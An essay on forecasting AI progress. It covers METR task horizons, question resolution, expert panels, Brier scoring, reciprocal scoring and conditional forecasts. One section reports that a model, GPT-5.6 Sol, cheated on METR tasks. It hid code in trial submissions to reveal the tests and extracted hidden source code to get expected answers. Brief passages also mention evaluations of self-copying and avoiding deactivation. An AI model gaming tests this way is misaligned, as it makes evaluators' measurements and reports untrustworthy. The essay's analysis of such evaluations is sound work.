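The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so they equal 0 when the chance is 50%. The number a reflects the system's ability, and b is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the log-odds to 0 gives the task horizon, 2^(a ÷ b) minutes. If a is 4 and b is 0.8, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. The log-odds of 80% are about 1.4, so the same system's horizon at 80% success is less than 10 minutes.

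*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by two Berkeley statisticians, refits METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. The assumption held up well for most task lengths but failed between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

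The statisticians' curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did. The estimates changed most for six AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new values fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new estimates are nearly the same. The statisticians do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result matters more for interpreting that growth, because some of the early growth took less improvement than the chart implies.

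They also found that repeated attempts give less information than METR's formula assumes. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. A system mostly either can do a task or can't, so running it ten times on one task gives much less information than running it once on each of ten tasks.

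METR has few long tasks, so it cannot measure long time horizons precisely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports that only weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Her forecast was clearly too low, but METR's task suite could not have distinguished a horizon of 24 hours from one of 40.

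In an informal poll, roughly a dozen METR staff put the chance that the horizon would have a clear value at the end of 2026 at only about 60%. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November extend the scale, but the Berkeley statisticians see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty should stay the same beyond the present range of about 30 hours. That relation could have another flat stretch, where the horizon would rise sharply without much improvement in ability, or a steep one. This possibility makes it hard to settle the dispute over whether the horizon follows an exponential or an S-curve.

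### One model, three task horizons

METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test, or using a forbidden method, instead of solving the task. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

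Each way of counting is defensible. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a given length, solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR drops those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On the example curve above, a change from 40% to 70% at every length would triple the horizon. METR's three figures differ by a factor of 24, probably because it has too few long tasks to estimate the curve well at long task lengths, so a handful of attempts can shift it a lot.

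That factor is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of growth at the recent rate. If a forecaster had given an 80% interval of 15 to 60 hours for the best model of mid-2026, the outcome would fall below, above, or far above her interval, depending on which of METR's three figures was used. Nobody could have fixed this by writing the question more carefully in 2024, because hardly anyone expected cheating to be common enough to need a rule.

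Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems have to work out unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, also depend on the software used with the model. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software that its developer's rivals cannot use, and 62.7% with the neutral software that the organisers provide for everyone. A question asking whether any system would pass 90% in 2026 could resolve either way, depending on which score counts.

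### Questions that lose their subject

The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' ability to persuade people. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, and Epoch AI recorded the question as having no answer. Persuasion risk remained, but several hundred people's forecasts went unscored because the question depended on OpenAI continuing to rate that risk.

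Health agencies also stopped publishing some data series, mostly after the emergency had passed, but they weren't reporting on their own products. OpenAI rates the danger of its own models and chooses which dangers to rate. Respondents to the survey knew this, and some gave lower probabilities because they thought the company had a reason to avoid higher ratings.

A forecaster can avoid depending on a company by describing a milestone in words. In January 2026 Cotra made ten such predictions, one easier and one harder in each of five areas. She gave about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In August she scored the predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

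| Task | Probability given | Status on 13 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Play Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game, like a top player with 50 hours' practice | 20% | Not yet |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding with 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Close, but no clear example |
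| Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not yet |
| Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | 80% | Probably done |
| Make an outstanding text adventure or visual novel | 20% | Not yet |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 mathematical olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal | 20% | Ambiguous |

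Only the olympiad result had an official record, and it was settled when several AI systems got full marks in July. The birthday party was harder to judge because nobody records which parties AI has planned. Fable thought it had probably happened without being documented, and Sol thought it probably hadn't happened. The visual novels sold as AI-made probably had more human help than one paragraph of instructions. For the mathematics paper, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-verified proofs, but several people told Cotra that AI still couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, and concluded that the prediction had been beaten "in spirit".

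Cotra's probabilities imply about five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they came at an even pace. Without the three unclear cases (the party, the visual novel and the paper), AI had managed two by then, which is a little slower than she predicted. Counting them brings the total to five, which is much faster. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it depends on her judgement about those three tasks.

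Her accuracy also depends on how the three are counted. If nothing more happened by December, her Brier score would be 0.22 with the three counted as failures, barely better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time. With the three counted as successes, it would be 0.16, the score that a perfectly calibrated person who gives probabilities of 80% and 20% should expect.

### Letting a panel decide

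The Forecasting Research Institute lets its panel decide the answers to the most ambiguous questions. The panelists' median forecast is an 80% chance that most of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that they will. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, so quoting 2050 without that condition makes AGI sound closer than the panel expects. The 40% is approximate because the two medians needn't come from the same person.

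A panel can weigh evidence that no single test captures, and it can't saturate. But its answer is an opinion, and people who have seen the same results can disagree. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, for example, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that people might look back on the model as the point when AGI was created. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 replied that even a perfect score on their test would not prove that. A forecast of whether the panel will agree is therefore partly a forecast of who will be on it and how strict they will be.

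Wording alone has a large effect on such opinions. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues reviewed, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. Different phrasings of the same definition moved the dates by 10 to 15 years.

The institute had a related problem with its own scenarios, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities experts gave each scenario. In November 2025 readers objected that a scenario can be the closest match without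 coming true, and that a share of votes is not a probability. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording.

Two panelists can both predict that 20% of the panel will call AI progress rapid and still disagree about AI. One may be sure that progress will be moderate, but that a fifth of the panel will be enthusiasts who call it rapid regardless. The other may see a 20% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to, which also averages to 20%. Only the second panelist's 20% is a probability of rapid progress, and the published average mixes both kinds of answer.

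A forecasting question judged by a panel measures what people expect the panel to think. That can track the real outcome well when the outcome is obvious. For example, if AI cures most cancers by 2030, the panel will presumably notice. In less clear cases, where the answer would be most useful, the question mostly measures how panelists expect each other to interpret its wording.

### The AI quantities closest to death counts

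Among AI outcomes, financial ones come closest to being well measured. Revenue is counted in the same unit every year and has no ceiling, and auditors check the accounts of companies listed on a stock exchange. Anthropic is now listed, so forecasters should soon have audited figures for one of the companies they follow most. Spending on chips and data centres has the same advantages.

Even revenue can be measured in more than one way. The AI Digest survey asked for annualised revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, and the median forecast of $16 billion was about half the outcome. If the three companies' revenue grew steadily, they also earned about $16 billion in total during 2025, so some respondents may have forecast the yearly total by mistake. Epoch AI thinks most understood the question, since nine of the 33 people who explained their forecasts clearly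 meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the yearly total.

The task horizon is the next most measurable outcome. It has a unit people understand and a record going back to GPT-2, though its value for the newest models depends on a few long tasks and a rule about cheating. Benchmark percentages are less measurable. Panel votes and milestones defined in words are the least measurable, although they often come closest to what people want to know.

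People forecast benchmark scores fairly well partly because the scores are easy to define and have clean records to extrapolate. The same features make the tasks easy for AI companies to train on. According to Newsroom America, companies have made large gains in coding and mathematics by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and find this much harder where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Cotra noticed this effect in her own list of tasks, which she had chosen partly because they were easy to specify. Counting COVID-19 deaths didn't cause more of them, but turning a skill into a benchmark probably makes AI systems improve at it faster than at skills nobody can score.

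Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that METR's tasks reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. He quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a computer scores every task, none involves working with or against other AI systems, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few punish a single mistake severely. His conclusion seems too strong, since a system that can finish a day of programming unaided is more dangerous in a criminal's hands than one that can't. But the missing features matter a great deal for risk, because whether AI systems cooperate against their operators, or make one disastrous error in a power grid, depends on conditions that METR left out so that it could score the tasks.

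The quantities closer to risk are much harder to measure. One is how much AI speeds up AI research, which determines how much time governments would have to react. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. Its own index of benchmarks gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, once it included newer, unreleased models. According to Infobae, Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Outsiders who forecast the speedup for 2027 may therefore never learn whose forecast was closer.

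Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on AI's real-world effects, since the survey's respondents did worst where they had the least data to extrapolate. For risk, the nearest equivalent to a death count would be a register of harmful incidents with fixed rules for what to include, kept by a body that doesn't sell AI. Like COVID-19 case counts in early 2020, the total would depend on how hard people looked. Companies would find most of the incidents themselves, so a rise could mean either more harm or better detection. Pandemic forecasters handled this problem by relying more on deaths, which were harder to miss. A register could likewise count severe incidents separately, although ideally the worst outcomes would never occur, leaving no data on them.

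## Slow resolution and forecasts that change the outcome

COVID-19 forecasters could check their accuracy quickly. A team that forecast next week's deaths for the US Forecast Hub had the official count within days, and could check its four-week forecasts within a month. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 79 weeks of these forecasts for 55 places at four horizons, so a team that submitted every forecast received about 17,000 scores. The XPT's participants gave their last answers in October 2022, but by mid-2025 only 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The next group resolves in 2030.

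Fast feedback helps forecasters correct themselves, and it may have helped the modellers whom McAndrew and Reich surveyed weekly in 2020. People who answered the XPT's questions about 2030 will wait about eight years for similar feedback. Feedback also lets others tell a forecaster's skill from luck, though this takes more questions than most readers would guess.

### How many questions it takes

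Take two forecasters whose Brier scores differ by 0.02 on average. On any single question the gap between them varies a lot, say with a standard deviation of 0.15. The number of independent questions needed to detect the difference is roughly:

questions = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 21², or about 440 questions.

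A difference of 0.02 is large enough to matter. An error in a probability adds its square to the expected Brier score, so being off by 14 percentage points on every question adds about 0.02. The table rearranges the formula to give the smallest difference that each number of questions would usually be enough to detect.

| Independent questions | Smallest detectable difference in Brier score | Equivalent error on every question |
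| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.13 | 36 points |
| 38 (resolved in the XPT so far) | 0.07 | 26 points |
| 172 (all XPT questions) | 0.03 | 18 points |
| 440 | 0.02 | 14 points |

The institute scored the XPT differently, so these figures only illustrate the size of the problem. They suggest that the near-tie between domain experts and superforecasters rules out a very large gap in skill but not a smaller one that would still be useful. At the XPT's rate so far, collecting 440 resolved questions would take more than 30 years.

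The calculation also assumes that the questions are unrelated, but scores on AI benchmarks tend to rise together. When every pair of questions has the same correlation r between the forecasters' score differences, n questions are worth only:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmarks are equivalent to 1.8 independent questions, and a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than two. With a correlation of 0.1, the XPT's 38 questions would be equivalent to about eight independent ones.

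Forecast errors in neighbouring weeks of an epidemic are also correlated, because a model that is too low this week will probably be too low next week. If the correlation between adjacent weeks is 0.8 and shrinks by the same factor with each further week, 79 weeks provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The Hub's 17,000 scores therefore contain much less information than 17,000 independent scores would. But the pandemic included several waves, so forecasters repeatedly faced growth, peaks and declines, whereas AI forecasters since 2022 have faced only fast progress.

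### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

Many people would like to use the resolved questions to decide whom to believe about the unresolved ones, which include the risk of human extinction. The XPT's experts put the chance of extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts said 20% and the superforecasters 9%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives these numbers in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, and warns that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of such unlikely events.

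The XPT does not help in choosing between them. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Someone who relied only on the most accurate quarter of participants would still not know whether to raise or lower their own estimates of those risks.

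The result doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. Accuracy over 38 questions is partly luck, which weakens any correlation with it. If lasting skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in the scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2, which is about the smallest that a study of 169 people would usually detect. The most skilled participants could therefore lean noticeably towards one view without this showing in the XPT's results. The participants were also similar in ability, which makes any link harder to detect.

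Even a strong correlation would only have shown what good short-run forecasters believe about 2100, and they could be wrong. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores does not show that someone can predict whether governments will control far more powerful systems in 2070. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about AGI, and cite an older analysis of 95 predictions of AI's arrival in which expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions".

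### Accuracy over decades in other fields

A proper test of forecasts ten or more years ahead takes at least ten years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes problems with the usual shortcut of looking up old forecasts. Writers tend to pick a few famous successes or failures, depending on what they want to argue. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge, and sometimes the data needed to check them no longer exist.

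The best evidence comes from surveys the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

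Specialists were clearly better on nuclear proliferation, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for everyone else. On borders they were no better, at 0.097 against 0.092. Errors grew with the forecast horizon on both topics, but about two and a half times as fast for borders. Knowledge of a field can thus remain useful for 25 years in some fields, but nobody knows whether AI is one of them.

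Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Only five of the 42 nuclear proliferation questions had resolved "yes" after 25 years. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all their answers were zero. AI has changed much faster than the number of nuclear powers, which probably makes it harder to forecast.

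The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a question closer to the one about AI risk. The table gives the average probabilities.

| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

No country used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists have the better scores so far. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. Their record doesn't help anyone choose a forecast for 2097, because the two groups almost agree about that year.

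### Short-run questions chosen for their bearing on the long run

Researchers can look for early events that would change people's minds about a distant one, instead of judging people by whatever questions resolve soon. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal, calls these "probative questions". For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the risk at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. (Karger gives 25% and 0.1% in the interview.) Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates most.

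Even the best question would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, on average. For example, participants considered whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. If it didn't happen, their estimate would fall to about 0.09%. Their estimate would therefore move by only about 0.02 percentage points on average, because they thought the result that would change it most was very unlikely.

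Karger does not think the two sides misunderstood each other. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and could mostly explain the opposing arguments, yet they hardly converged. The two groups gave probabilities of 90% and 88% that AI systems would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, to a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next 1,000 years that included extinction and the loss of half the population. Much of the dispute seems to be about whether the danger comes this century or later, and events before 2030 can provide little evidence about that.

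These results depend on participants' predictions of how they would change their minds. Someone who expects to dismiss an alarming evaluation may react differently when it appears on the news. The study also had 22 participants, whom the institute selected because they disagreed, so it provides little evidence about the many people with views in between. Asking the same participants again in 2030 would be more informative than the original study.

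Short-run questions can guide decisions even when they don't settle the disagreement about long-term risk. Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials choose in advance observable events that would trigger a review of their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A sceptic and a pessimist could agree on such a trigger, and on what to do when it occurs, without agreeing on the risk by 2100.

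### Paying people to predict another group's forecast

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward forecasters without waiting for questions to resolve. Organisers divide people with strong forecasting records into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person earns a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median, so the organisers can pay it the day the tournament closes, even if the question is about 2100.

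The method works if each forecaster believes that the other team is careful and unbiased. Her best guess at their answer is then her best guess at the truth. Forecasters could avoid the work by all answering zero, since their answers would match and they would all collect the prize. Karger and colleagues argue that one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious is enough to prevent this, provided that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. Large teams also reduce the incentive to ignore obscure information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an article, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will.

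The weak point is a forecaster who believes the other team is wrong. In a model that Karger and colleagues use, her best forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = (α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of others) ÷ (α + π)

α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize. If she thinks a risk is 20%, expects the others to say 4%, and π is three times α, she does best to report 8%. A larger prize would move her report closer to 4%. This incentive is a serious problem for forecasts of AI risk, where people know roughly what each camp believes.

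Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known outcomes. In June 2021 about 1,300 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly promised them a prize for coming closest to the outcome, a prize for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, or a prize drawn by lot. Seventeen superforecasters competed separately for accuracy. The table shows each group's median error on a scale where the average member of the lottery group scores 0 and lower is better. (A few very inaccurate people pull that average up, which is why all the medians are negative.)

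| Group | People | Error of median forecasts | Error of full ranges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For median forecasts, the two prizes worked equally well and both beat the lottery. For full ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the ordinary prize. This is good evidence that rewarding people for predicting other forecasters can motivate them as well as rewarding them for predicting events. But all the questions resolved within four weeks, and participants could look up the latest values as a common starting point. Extinction risk has no comparable value to look up, so their common starting point would be much weaker.

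A second study applied the method to questions that nobody could score. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each estimated US COVID-19 deaths for that year, first without any sudden change in policy and then under each of 13 hypothetical federal policies. The difference between the two forecasts was the policy's estimated effect. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than the forecasters had assumed.

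The forecasts that assumed no policy change could be checked against actual deaths, and they were much too low. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was 110,000, and 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Two careful teams can therefore agree closely and both be wrong, and reciprocal scoring still rewards them. The same would happen with AI if both teams shared the habits that made the XPT's participants underestimate benchmark scores.

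In an anonymous survey after the tournament, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. For AI, the method seems most useful for getting careful answers to questions people would otherwise answer by guessing, but it doesn't provide an independent check on those answers.

### Forecasts that change what happens

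An epidemic forecast can change the course of the epidemic. On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. The projection was one of several reasons the government ordered a lockdown a week later. The UK recorded about 75,000 COVID-19 deaths that year. The difference doesn't show that the projection was wrong, because people did change their behaviour.

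When people respond to a published forecast, it may be impossible to publish a correct one. Suppose a catastrophe has a 40% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts, and that the government acts only when the published risk is at least 20%. If the forecaster publishes 20% or more, the government acts and the risk is 5%. If she publishes less than 20%, it does nothing and the risk is 40%. Her number is wrong in both cases, but she can avoid this problem by publishing both conditional figures, 40% without action and 5% with it, which are also more useful to the government.

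Ordinary scoring penalizes forecasters whose warnings prevent the event they warned about. If the government acts on the 40% forecast and the event doesn't happen, the forecaster gets a worse Brier score (0.16) than someone who said 5% and was ignored (0.0025). Over many cases, the people who give useful warnings would look like the worst forecasters.

Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became the basis of the semiconductor industry's planning. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose out if they fell behind the curve. They think AI forecasts could either speed up progress or slow it down. Predictions of fast progress attract money and researchers, but they may also provoke regulation or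 caution.

In 2026 AI laboratories paused training and delayed releases. Forecasts may have played little part, since a company can pause because of what its models have already done, but the pauses affect how forecasts are scored either way. If a question asks for the best score by a publicly available model at the end of the year, a delayed release can make a forecaster who judged AI's abilities accurately look too optimistic. Question writers can reduce the problem by asking separately when a system will first reach the score and when the public will be able to use that system, although outsiders may learn the first date much later.

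### Conditional forecasts and how to score them

Someone might give a 60% chance that AI will automate most programming by 2030 if no government restricts training. Organisers usually give such a conditional forecast an ordinary Brier score if the condition holds and cancel the question if it doesn't. Prediction markets similarly refund traders when the condition fails, as Scott Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten. Forecasters still do best by answering honestly under this rule, because their forecasts count only when the condition holds.

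Cancelling a conditional forecast when its condition isn't met is fair, but it leaves no result to learn from. A forecaster can therefore protect her record by attaching unlikely conditions to her boldest claims. Organisers can partly prevent this by also asking for the probability of the condition, which they can score whether or not the condition is met. If she gave a 90% chance that no government would restrict training, and one did, she gets a Brier score of 0.81 on that question even though her conditional forecast is void.

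Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as causal claims. Karger and colleagues use mask mandates as an example. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when deaths are high, so forecasters may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they believe that mandates save lives. The invented figures below assume that a mandate cuts deaths by 10%.

| Wave | Chance of this wave | Chance of a mandate | Deaths without mandate | Deaths with mandate |
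| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 300,000 | 270,000 |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 100,000 | 90,000 |

If there is a mandate, the wave is probably severe, and expected deaths are 0.8 × 270,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 234,000. Without a mandate, they are 0.2 × 300,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 140,000. Someone who compared the two totals would conclude that the mandate causes 94,000 deaths, even though it reduces deaths in both severe and mild waves.

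Forecasts about AI pauses are prone to the same mistake. Laboratories are most likely to pause when something has alarmed them, so the risk of a catastrophe could well be higher in the cases where they pause, even if pausing makes everyone safer. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately with everything else unchanged. Such a question can never resolve, because we can observe only one course of events, so they paired it with reciprocal scoring.

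Games offer another way to test the skill. According to Alexander, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one thing, play on, and compare the change's forecast effect with its actual effect. This can show whether an AI system or a person understands the difference between conditional and causal questions, though a good record in Freeciv is weak evidence of good judgement about AI policy.

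AI Futures' timeline forecasts are conditional too, because they assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption can only make the dates too early, so an unconditional forecast has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 at full speed and a 20% chance with a deliberate slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%.

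The pauses of 2026 have already violated the assumption to some degree, but cancelling the forecasts would throw away most of the evidence about their accuracy. It would be better to measure how much of any error the pauses could explain. If a milestone arrives 18 months later than forecast and the leading companies paused training for a total of six months, the pauses account for at most about six months of the delay, and probably less, because researchers kept working during them. The remaining year is the forecaster's own error. For its model-based forecasts, the AI Futures Project could also rerun the equations with the actual growth in computing power and the actual pauses, then compare the new date with what happened.

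"As fast as technically feasible" is also hard to check, since nobody outside the companies knows how fast they could have gone. A forecaster could replace it with a condition anyone can observe, such as no leading company publicly announcing a training pause of more than three months. Choosing the condition before the forecast's target date matters more than the exact wording, because afterwards the forecaster can blame almost any delay on caution.
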